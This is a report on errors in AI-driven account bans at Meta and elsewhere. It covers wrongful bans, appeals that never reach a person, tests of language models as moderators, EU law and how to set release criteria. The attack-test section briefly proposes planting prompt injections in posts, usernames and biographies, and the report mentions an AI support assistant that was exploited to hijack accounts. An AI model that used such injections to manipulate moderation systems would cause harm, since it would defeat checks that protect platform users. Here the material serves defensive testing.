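The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* described several account bans in August 2025. Instagram banned a former teacher in London that May, accusing him of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him that he had done nothing wrong. Within hours of the BBC questioning Meta, he was banned again, this time on Facebook too, where he got his account back two days later. Meta banned a 21-year-old woman in Texas for just over two weeks on the same accusation, and restored her account about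 seven hours after the BBC raised her case. It never told her which post had caused the ban. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to the Facebook groups where he found support for 12 days because of an alleged cybersecurity violation.

In the teacher's case, a human reviewer agreed with the mistaken ban, so a company that measured errors against the reviewer's verdict would have recorded the ban as correct.

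On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. Organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes. Meta's spokesperson first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said that network security systems had detected a tool based on the AI model Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had made an error. If his second explanation is right, the bot defences were at fault, and testing the model that reads posts would not have revealed the problem, however thorough the test.

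Other cases are credible but unresolved. In early 2026, Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’* reported that Meta had accused a great-grandmother of child exploitation, possibly over a family photograph. It also described a restaurant owner who faced the same accusation after posting a video of her staff with the words "love these kids". Both women were guessing at the cause, because Meta had not identified the post. A third woman, a printer, told the station that Meta had suspended her accounts in 2024 after what she suspected was an attempted hack.

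The larger numbers are counts of complaints. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, and a petition against wrongful bans grew from over 36,000 signatures in August 2025 to nearly 56,000 by the end of January 2026. Massachusetts recorded more than 300 complaints against Meta in 2025, but these covered all kinds of problems. The Oversight Board received over 750 public comments in its first case on account bans, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation. Some of these people may have deserved their bans, and some who signed the petition may never have lost an account. Many wrongly banned users will not have complained publicly, especially about an accusation of this kind. The true total could be lower or much higher than any of these numbers. Meta did not comment to the BBC on the individual cases and has denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, though it acknowledged one with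 Facebook groups.

Meta's EU figures allow a rough check on the child exploitation accusations, although they cover posts rather than accounts. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 170,480 posts in the EU under its child exploitation policy. Users filed 30,372 complaints, and Instagram restored 13,940 posts, equal to 46% of the number of complaints. Some restored posts may date from an earlier period. Even so, thousands of people in the EU evidently had a post removed under this policy and got it back within months.

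### Reversal rates in EU reports

Account closures are far more common. Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU in the same half-year, 40.4 million of them automatically. It received 11.9 million complaints and restored 4.6 million accounts. The reversal rate is 39% when measured against complaints and about 11% when measured against closures. Other published figures have different denominators.

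| Source and period | Decisions considered | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, first half of 2025 | Account closures that users complained about | 39% |
| Instagram, first half of 2025 | All account closures | 11% |
| Facebook and Instagram, first half of 2025 | Everything the software acted on automatically | 4.1% |
| All platforms under the DSA, up to early 2026 | Decisions that users appealed to the platform | 30% |
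| Tumblr, second half of 2025 | Appeals by users | 42% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Disputes in which it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, same period | Account suspensions in which it saw the content | 35% |

The fourth row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the fifth from Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, and the last two from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Appeals Centre is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU.

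These figures don't measure the error rate of the whole system. People who complain are more likely than others to have been wronged, so the rates for appeals exaggerate the share of all decisions that were mistaken. The rates for all decisions probably understate that share, because many people never complain and platforms reject some valid complaints. Meta warns that some restored items were not removed in error and that some items removed in error are never restored. Fraudsters may also win some appeals against account closures.

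The Appeals Centre decided against the platform in 88% of about 10,300 cases, but most of these were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content. Only the roughly 2,900 cases in which it saw the content provide evidence about the accuracy of platforms' decisions. It had received more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions but had seen the content in fewer than 150 cases, which are too few and too unusual to represent the rest.

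TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. For the second half of the year, it said that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. The two figures may not be comparable, because the second covers only automated decisions and TikTok may have calculated them differently. If they did measure the same thing, the share of errors would have tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

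Meta's figures by language are more useful because the company calculated them all the same way. They measure how much of the content that Instagram's software acted on in each language was later restored.

| Language | Share later restored | Human reviewers for the language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| English | 6.7% | 310 |
| German | 7.1% | 635 |
| Estonian | 16.8% | 3 |
| Finnish | 18.2% | 22 |
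| Dutch | 21.3% | 111 |
| Danish | 22.1% | 23 |

The software may make more mistakes in Danish than in Spanish, or Danish users may appeal more often. The small number of reviewers could also contribute, because the software learns from their decisions. But Maltese had only one reviewer and a rate of 9.1%, so staffing alone cannot explain the pattern. Separating these causes would require independent labels.

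### Tests of language models as moderators

Majumdar and colleagues supplied such labels for 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled disagreements. They then gave several models Bluesky's full policy and compared the results on different kinds of posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% were harmful. In another 1,000 that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful or sensitive, the researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7%.

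| System | Random posts: precision | Random posts: recall | Already labelled: precision | Already labelled: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 88% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

Precision drops on random posts because of the base rate effect. A vendor that tested GPT-5.6 only on posts someone had already flagged would report that 87% of the model's flags were right, but on ordinary traffic only 31% were. The base rate does not explain the drop in recall, which suggests that the harmful posts in the random sample were also harder to recognise. That sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so its figures are imprecise. The perfect recall on labelled posts in the last row is automatic, because Bluesky's system chose those posts.

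None of the models flagged any of another 1,000 posts, which came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. A company that tested only such obviously harmless posts would have found no false positives.

The researchers also picked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled ones it had. About 35% were harmful. The models caught 84% to 88% of these, so they could help the existing system. They did best with detailed enforcement rules, which roughly halved the number of posts they flagged compared with short definitions alone. But when Gemma and Qwen had to cite the rules behind their decisions on already labelled posts, about 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have been relevant, but testers should write cases for each rule to find out.

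Evidence on languages is more limited. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.87 for English, 0.85 for Spanish and 0.81 for Urdu. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The models are now old, and the differences are smaller than those in Meta's reversal rates. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that people in multilingual societies often mix languages or write one in another's script, and that most safety tests contain no such text.

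Translating posts before moderating them introduces its own errors. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but it gave no accuracy figures by language.

### A test plan

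A platform can begin by running the new system without letting it act. According to Meta's EU report, before a full launch the software only logs what it would have done, and people check those decisions against current posts and accounts. Nobody loses an account during the test, and violations are as common in the test data as on the platform.

At least two trained people should label each sampled case without seeing the software's verdict, the number of reports or each other's answers. A third should settle disagreements. Reviewers who know that the system has flagged an account for child exploitation may look for reasons to agree. For an account ban, they need the whole history the system used, and they should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient. Another AI model is a poor substitute for these reviewers if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. This is a concern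 at Meta, which said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure how common rule-breaking content is.

**Samples of banned and untouched accounts.** A random sample of 1,000 proposed bans is enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure because violators are rare among untouched accounts. In the illustrative case above, 5,000 of the 99.8 million untouched accounts were violators, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.5 violators on average.

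Testers can improve on this by sampling more heavily where missed violators are likely, such as among accounts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the million highest-scoring untouched accounts contain 4,000 of the 5,000 missed violators. A sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 40, enough for a rough estimate. Testers still need a random sample of the rest. If they check 10,000 of those accounts and find no violators, the rest could still contain up to about 30,000. The system's recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%, so the test would not establish that the system caught 95% of violators.

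Testers should report precision and recall separately for each policy, language and penalty, because spam and English can dominate an average. Languages with little traffic need larger samples than their share would give them, and native speakers should write and label the cases, including some that mix languages. Testers can also submit the same post with a different stated country or follower count. The verdict should not change unless the policy makes that detail relevant.

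**Attack tests.** Testers should use their own accounts and try at least these attacks:

- They rewrite a forbidden post repeatedly in response to the system's decisions, and record how many attempts it takes to get through with the meaning intact.
- They put prompt injections in a post, a username and a biography.
- They report a harmless account once and an identical one hundreds of times, from many accounts. The invariant is that the number of reports never changes the verdict.
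- They simulate a hijacking, in which an account logs in from a new place, changes its password and posts forbidden material. The right response is to remove the posts and freeze the account for its owner, without a permanent ban.

Tests for the last two attacks need to cover the whole process, because a rate limit or an automatic strike may close the victim's account even if the model judges each post correctly.

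## Help desks, escalation and appeals to a person

When software mistakenly locks out or bans an account owner, letting a person decide helps only if people decide better than the software. Criminals were already fooling and bribing support staff before companies gave AI assistants the same powers.

### Support staff who let attackers in

Attackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer on 17 April 2025. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had convincingly impersonated someone and that a third party was involved. The claim that they persuaded an IT help desk to reset an employee's password comes from press reports. Tata Consultancy Services, which ran help desk services for the retailer, said that nobody had compromised its systems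 or users.

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, was attacked in August 2023 and sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over the attack in July 2025. Clorox alleges that a caller claiming to be an employee asked for a password and a Cognizant agent supplied one without checking who was calling. It also alleges that an agent reset the employee's second login factor, and it seeks $380 million in damages. In its complaint, Clorox quotes what it says are transcripts of the calls. These are better evidence than a summary, but Clorox chose what to quote. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

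Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data. It reported in a filing in Maine that 69,461 people were affected. The data included contact details and images of identity documents, which the criminals wanted so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. Stricter questions for callers would not have prevented the data theft, because the workers already had access to the records.

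### People and AI compared

| | Human support desk | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of failure | Unknown, because companies rarely count the impostors they fail to notice | Measured in simulations, but rarely in live use |
| Speed | One conversation per employee, though an insider can copy records in bulk | Thousands of conversations a day |
| Repeatability | A trick may fail with the next employee, but the attacker can keep calling | A trick that works once may work in every conversation until the company fixes the fault |
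| Traceability | Recordings and access logs, if the company keeps them, and an employee who can be questioned | A full log of messages and tool calls, if the company keeps one, but the model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong |

The difference in speed is smaller than it looks when employees can open many records. If the Coinbase thefts ran from 26 December 2024, the start date in the Maine filing, until the company discovered them on 11 May, they affected about 500 people a day, compared with about 450 a day in the Instagram breach. The harm differed, since the bribed workers copied data while the Instagram attackers obtained password resets, but both groups benefited from access that was far too broad.

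Nobody appears to have published the figures needed to tell which kind of help desk is safer: how many impostors contact each kind, how many succeed, and how many genuine account owners are refused. Known cases are a poor substitute because companies usually disclose only large failures and may never discover smaller ones, such as a desk giving away one account a week.

A platform could run the comparison itself by randomly assigning trained testers to employees or to the assistant, with the same stories and test accounts. Detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4% would take roughly 1,140 attempts on each side, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That is a large exercise for a human desk, but feasible for a company with millions of support requests.

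Until such figures exist, human agents should follow the same fixed checks as the assistant. People are more useful for decisions that no rule can settle, such as whether a family photograph breaks a policy on child exploitation.

### The Oversight Board's decision of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a whole account. Meta had permanently disabled the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025, and referred five of its posts to the Board. Two showed a journalist's face under a bullseye, and a third directed a sexual insult at her. The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation.

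The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It judged the bullseye posts to be credible threats to the journalist's life. Meta had already barred the account from live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the owner's behaviour had not changed.

Most of the criticism was about how Meta reached the right result. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist had complained twice to employees she knew. After the first complaint, it removed the insult but left the threats up. The Board wrote that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse.

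It also found Meta's rules hard to follow. A 30-day restriction on creating content could follow five strikes according to one page and ten according to another. Instagram had no penalty between a ban on live broadcasting and permanent closure, and only accounts with more than 1,000 followers could broadcast live. Reviewers lacked a clear framework for deciding when a single violation was bad enough to close an account.

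The Board argued that an appeal is not an effective review if it sends the decision back through the same automated process with the same inputs. It wanted users to be able to give written reasons for their appeals, and human reviewers to have priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation closes an account. Many commenters complained to the Board that appeals were denied within moments, though the Board called these reports anecdotal.

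The Meta Oversight Board's decision states that, as a pilot, it "does not include formal recommendations to Meta". It offers guiding principles to the whole industry instead, and the Board expects to issue formal recommendations in later account cases. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* correctly says that the Board made no formal recommendations. Several other reports say that it made recommendations, among them MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* and an analysis by SMEX, which lists five categories of them.

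Meta welcomed the decision and promised "initial responses" to what it also called recommendations, according to MediaPost. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reported that the Board's process gave the company 60 days. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) reports that Meta did not answer when the broadcaster RNZ asked at the end of October whether it would act on the Board's points. No substantive response appeared to be public by early December.

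Meta has, however, referred a second case to the Oversight Board, which announced it on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account because its profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders and its name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer had assessed the picture after two users reported the account. The announcement is labelled "User Appeal", but according to its text Meta referred the case and the account's owner never appealed.

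Meta therefore chose both cases, and neither involves an account owner who asked the Board to correct a mistaken ban. After the June decision, McConnell, a Board member, explained in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board did not yet have a mandate to accept account cases. Banned users cannot appeal to the Board, though it can criticise the appeals process.

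### Appeals that reached nobody

On 21 July 2026, The New York Times described the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never said which post was at fault. Hanson appealed, and Meta refused a week later, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

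The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts, and the only way to appeal* (2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened.

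Meta's spokesman cited the company's figures on how its newer AI outperforms human reviewers, The Next Web reports, and said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. After investigating, Meta said that two of the five bans were mistakes, including the Hansons', that two followed a hack and that one was justified, KOCPC reports. Five accounts chosen by a newspaper cannot give an error rate. But Meta's reply is about the accuracy of bans, and the users also complained that nobody had corrected the wrong ones, which a better classifier would not fix.

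The case CBC reported is less clear. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. She then paid $14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her request because she had reached her limit of support interactions. *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram*, a French article on the case, notes that Meta lists contact with a human agent only under plans costing $149.99 and $499.99 a month.

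Meta had not replied when The Canadian Press published *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a post on the SmarterArticles blog, says Meta later referred the news agency to a post about its support tools and did not answer CBC. Ault suspects a hack because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, but the blog stresses that nobody outside Meta knows why the accounts were closed. The case therefore provides good evidence about the appeal but almost none about whether the ban was wrong.

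These reports are hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March that people would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, as relayed in Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). An answer within minutes suggests, but does not prove, that no person reviewed Ault's case. Infobae also cites a Guardian report of 25 November in which Meta employees said that reaching somebody who can reverse a decision had become much harder, even for people who know an insider. Meta responded that users can appeal.

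The monitoring group Repro Uncensored has records of 296 cases in which the user reported appealing, and it found a documented answer in only 98 of them. The group did not establish whether a person wrote those answers, and its cases are ones that people reported to it.

### What a working route to a person needs

An appeal route has to work without access to the lost account. According to TechRound, Meta's help pages tell banned users to log in to request a review, but someone whose password a thief has changed can't log in. Some people who submitted comments to the Board had opened a new account just to buy support, and Meta then closed that account too, for evading the ban. A public web page that issues a case number would avoid both problems.

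An appeals page gives attackers another way into an account, so it needs the same protection as account recovery. An impostor could pose as a banned user and appeal the ban to try to take over the account. A successful appeal should restore the account with the contact details it had before the ban, or before the hijacking if there was one. Changing these details should require a separate identity check.

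Whoever hears the appeal should not have made the first decision. SMEX notes that the Board had recommended in October 2025 that reviewers should not assess appeals against their own decisions. If a model made the first decision, running it again is not an independent review, because it will probably repeat its mistake. A human reviewer who sees only the model's summary is not very independent either.

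The reviewer therefore needs the original post, the rule, the owner's explanation and the account's login history. The login history is essential in cases like Rodney's, where the material may have broken the rules but somebody else posted it. The owner can't give an explanation without knowing the post and the rule. Two women in Maryland told WMAR-2 News that they had asked what they had done wrong, and one said Meta had refused to explain, citing privacy and security. Meta has a legitimate reason to hide how it detects offenders, but it can identify a post without revealing that.

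Reaching a person helps little if that person cannot change the decision. A reporter for HK01's *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！* tried Meta's appeal routes on seven suspended Instagram accounts and recovered five. The agents available through a paid plan could not restore an account themselves, only forward the case to an internal team. In Brazil, a judge ordered Meta on 26 May to restore a small newspaper's Facebook page within five days. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that weeks later the page was still offline and its editors had not reached a human at the company.

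Finally, the platform has to answer by a deadline and avoid adding to the damage while the user waits. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand, waited nine months before learning that a video of her toddler on a beach had caused her ban. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer there, could not switch off his advertisements after Meta suspended him, and by late October the company had charged him $1,319.39 for the advertisements, FutureFive reports. A platform can pause billing and keep the account's data until the appeal is over.

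Slow or closed routes also create business for fraudsters. Ross-Davie paid $200 to someone who promised to restore her account and later concluded it was a scam. HK01's reporter was quoted $6,000 for one account.

The main objection to human review is cost. Instagram received 11.9 million complaints about closed accounts in the EU in half a year. If we assume, for illustration, that a reviewer spent five minutes on each and worked 850 hours in that time, the platform would need about 1,170 full-time reviewers. That is about a fifth of the 5,900 people Meta now employs on moderation for the EU, so the cost is considerable but not prohibitive. Many complaints will come from spammers, and software can filter out the obvious ones. A person should make the final decision when an established account faces permanent closure or the accusation is serious.

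### Rights to human review in the EU

EU law already requires some of this, through two separate laws.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

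It is difficult to decide which bans are significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The case is much stronger for an account that someone's income depends on than for a rarely used profile. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A reviewer who merely confirms what the software proposes may therefore not satisfy the law.

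Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes their content or suspends or closes their account for breaking the law or its terms. The platform must give a reasoned answer without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The article sets no deadline for the answer and does not specify how closely a person must examine each case, so a platform could claim to comply even if a person looked at each case only very briefly.

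In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence with their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law.

Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform usually pays the fees, and the user pays little or nothing. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform. It also depends on the platform to supply the content, which Appeals Centre Europe rarely received in disputes over suspended accounts.

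| | GDPR Article 22 | DSA Articles 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Individuals in the EU | Individuals and businesses in the EU |
| Which companies | Any that handle their personal data within the law's reach | Online platforms, except most small ones |
| Which decisions | Fully automated ones with significant effects | Removals, restrictions and account closures under the law or the platform's terms, including refusals to act on a report |

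Nationality does not matter under either law. The Hansons, working from Portugal, could have gone to a certified body after Meta told them they could not request another review. Ault in Toronto and McDowall in New Zealand had no such right.

Even in the EU, locked-out account owners are in a weaker position than banned ones. If software rejects an owner's selfie during account recovery, the platform has not punished the owner for breaking its terms, so Article 20 probably does not apply. Article 22 might apply if the refusal is fully automated and the loss is serious enough.

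### Testing the route

A platform can test its appeals process by banning test accounts that have long, harmless histories, using false accusations under several policies. Testers without inside contacts then appeal from ordinary phones in several languages. They record whether a person reviewed the case, what evidence that person had, and whether the account was restored with the right contact details. The test should also include some justified bans, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every ban would get a perfect score.

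**Time to reach a person.** Figures on how long appeals take to reach a person must include the appeals that never do. Suppose 50 of 100 testers reach a person after two days on average and the other 50 are still waiting after a month. Reporting "two days on average" would be badly misleading because it describes only the first group. The platform should publish the share of all appeals that reached a person within a day, a week and a month.

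With the company's permission, testers phone or write to support staff posing as the owners of test accounts, or appeal bans on accounts that are not theirs. Each attempt needs a matching honest request, as in the tests of the assistant. To test for bribed insiders, the company can have a cooperating employee open hundreds of test records without a support case and see whether anything blocks the access or raises an alarm. Offering employees bribes as a test would be unfair and possibly unlawful.

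Reviewers tend to accept what software tells them, a habit known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who sorted breast scans into standard risk categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
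|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. These percentages do not transfer directly to moderation, and the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the gap could come from harder scans. They do show how much accuracy a human check can lose. The invented moderation example above assumed that reviewers clear 90% of innocent accounts, which gave 9,990 wrongful bans and a precision of 90%. If they cleared only 45%, wrongful bans would rise to 54,945 and precision would fall to about 62%.

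A platform can measure how seeing the software's verdict affects reviewers by giving two groups the same planted cases and showing the verdict to only one. The effect is the difference in how many wrongful bans the two groups uphold. The group that doesn't see the verdict needs a queue that also contains accounts nobody has flagged, because reviewers who know that every case is an appeal against a ban already know what the software decided.

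## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release

Tests protect users only if the company has decided beforehand which results would stop a release. When Meta announced its support assistant in March 2026, it said it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems" (Help Net Security, *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, 2026). By Meta's dating, the breach began 29 days after the announcement. Meta has not published which test results it required before launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests missed the fault or never covered it.

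### Turning results into a decision

A broken invariant should block release, however well the other tests went. If one reset link reaches an unverified address, the same code will probably send another to anyone who makes the same request. The company can still release the assistant without the reset tool.

Companies cannot eliminate some errors, such as software refusing genuine faces, so these errors need a limit. A named person has to accept or reject the remaining risks, which are those the tests did not measure. The table gives examples, with invented limits.

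| Finding | Condition for release | If the system does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A reset link goes to an unverified address | No such case anywhere in the grid | Release without the reset tool |
| An honest request leads to a wrong but reversible action | 95% upper bound below 0.1% | Fix the cause and test on new cases |
| The identity check refuses rightful owners | Below 3% overall and 4% in every group tested | Offer another method first |
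| Nobody has tested the selfie check against injected video | A named executive accepts the risk until a set date | Release without the selfie check |

The company should set the limits before it sees the results, because a team that has just measured 0.3% will find reasons to accept that figure.

Whoever accepts a risk should sign a short record of what is unknown, which users could be harmed and how badly, and when the acceptance expires. That person needs the authority to delay the launch and should not earn a bonus for meeting the launch date. They must not be allowed to accept a broken invariant, because then every blocking condition would become negotiable.

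Meta's leaders already have to make a similar certification. The company's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that its privacy programme complies. A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties.

Strict conditions also delay useful assistants, so locked-out account owners wait longer to get back in. That delay can justify a looser limit on ordinary errors, but not releasing a tool with a known security flaw.

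### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an assistant takes a wrong action in a share *p* of requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20. Taking natural logarithms gives

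n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies it to an assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong actions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
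| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A test of 3,000 conversations without a mistake is still consistent with 100 wrong actions a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

Each failure raises the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one failure and about 6.3 with two. Two failures in 3,000 trials are therefore not enough to show that a system meets a limit of 0.1%, because the upper bound is 0.21%, even though the observed rate is only 0.07%.

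Teams can easily overstate *n*. If they run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the assistant always behaves the same way within a scenario, *n* is 30, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. This is likely with simulated customers, because a language model tends to write similar messages each time.

Repeated testing can also produce a run with no failures by luck. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If a team tries ten slightly different prompts, each with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore keep a final set of cases that it has never used for development, and run it once on the version it intends to release. A later change to the model or the prompt makes the old bound on the failure rate unreliable.

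### Why the bound fails against attackers

The rule of three assumes that live requests resemble the trials. This is roughly true of honest customers if the team has sampled real requests well, but attackers choose their requests, repeat whatever works and tell others about it.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 always gets the assistant to take a wrong action. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 74% of the time and give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. An attacker who found the wording would succeed every time.

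The Instagram fault was easier to trigger than that. A test in which 3,000 owners typed the address on their account would still have found nothing wrong. Its bound would have applied to owners who did the same, but not to thieves, who would have typed a different address.

For attacks on the model, the useful evidence is how hard capable people tried to break it. Testers should record their hours, their methods, what they knew about the system and whether they could adapt after each refusal. If they fail to break in after 400 hours, the company can't calculate an attacker's success rate from that, but it can compare those hours with what a thief could earn. It should also work out what attackers could take if the model did everything they asked. If they could take over any account, no amount of conversation testing is enough to justify release.

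A fixed check needs evidence that it covers every case, and more random trials add little. Running one cell of the password reset grid 3,000 times gives less information than running all 54 cells once. The company should want four things:

- a review of the code showing that every path to the action passes through the check
- a correct result in every cell of the grid
- a trial in which engineers deliberately remove the check and confirm that the tests then fail
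- a comparison showing that the live version and its settings match the ones they tested

The third item guards against a test that would pass whatever the code did. For a small rule, engineers can also prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. But the proof covers only the code they modelled, so it doesn't apply to a request that takes another route.

### Who does the testing

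| Testers | Main strength | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the design and can test every change | Faults that follow from its own assumptions |
| Internal security team | Knows the company's other systems and old entry points | Features nobody told it about, especially small experiments |
| Outside testers | Have seen other companies' failures and did not build the system | Anything outside the contract, or too slow to find in the time allowed |
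| Bug bounty hunters | Try many unusual ideas at their own expense | Unreleased features, harm to honest users and faults that pay little |

A product team that believes the account system compares the addresses will probably not test whether it does, and its members also want to launch. Someone outside the team should therefore write or approve the invariants. The team should still do most of the routine testing, because nobody else can rerun it after every change.

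An internal security team can fill that role if it has the power to stop a launch. It is more independent than the product team, though both ultimately report to the same executives.

Outside testers cost more and need time to learn the system. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day each, two people working for three weeks would cost $60,000. The delay and giving outsiders access to code and test accounts may matter more to the company than the fee. The testers also have a commercial reason to keep the client happy. A company can reduce this problem by having its security team hire the testers and by sending their full report to whoever approves the release.

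Bounty hunters earn money only when they find something, and they sometimes find this kind of fault. In 2022, Meta paid $163,000 to a researcher who found a flaw in Facebook's phone-based account recovery. The flaw could have let an attacker reset the password of an account without 2FA, which is very similar to what happened at Instagram four years later.

A bug bounty programme usually begins after release, when criminals can look for the same faults. Some programmes exclude social engineering, the method people use against support desks. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because the company doesn't know how many people looked for faults. Very few people may have looked if the feature is available only to some users in two countries.

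It is reasonable to require an outside test before any member of the public can use an assistant that can change who controls an account, but a chatbot that only explains rules does not need one.

### Duties that bind

Several laws require a company to assess risks or take reasonable precautions, but no law sets a required number of test conversations or a maximum rate of stolen accounts. The table shows the main laws as of early December 2026.

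| Law | When it applies | Relevance to release |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 32 | Since May 2018 | Security must suit the risk, and the company must test it regularly |
| GDPR Article 35 | Since May 2018 | The company must assess the impact first if the risk to people is likely to be high |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Since 2023 for the first very large platforms | Platforms must assess serious risks to society before adding functions likely to affect them critically |
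| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Mostly other kinds of system |
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | In force | Companies may not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, which includes careless data security |

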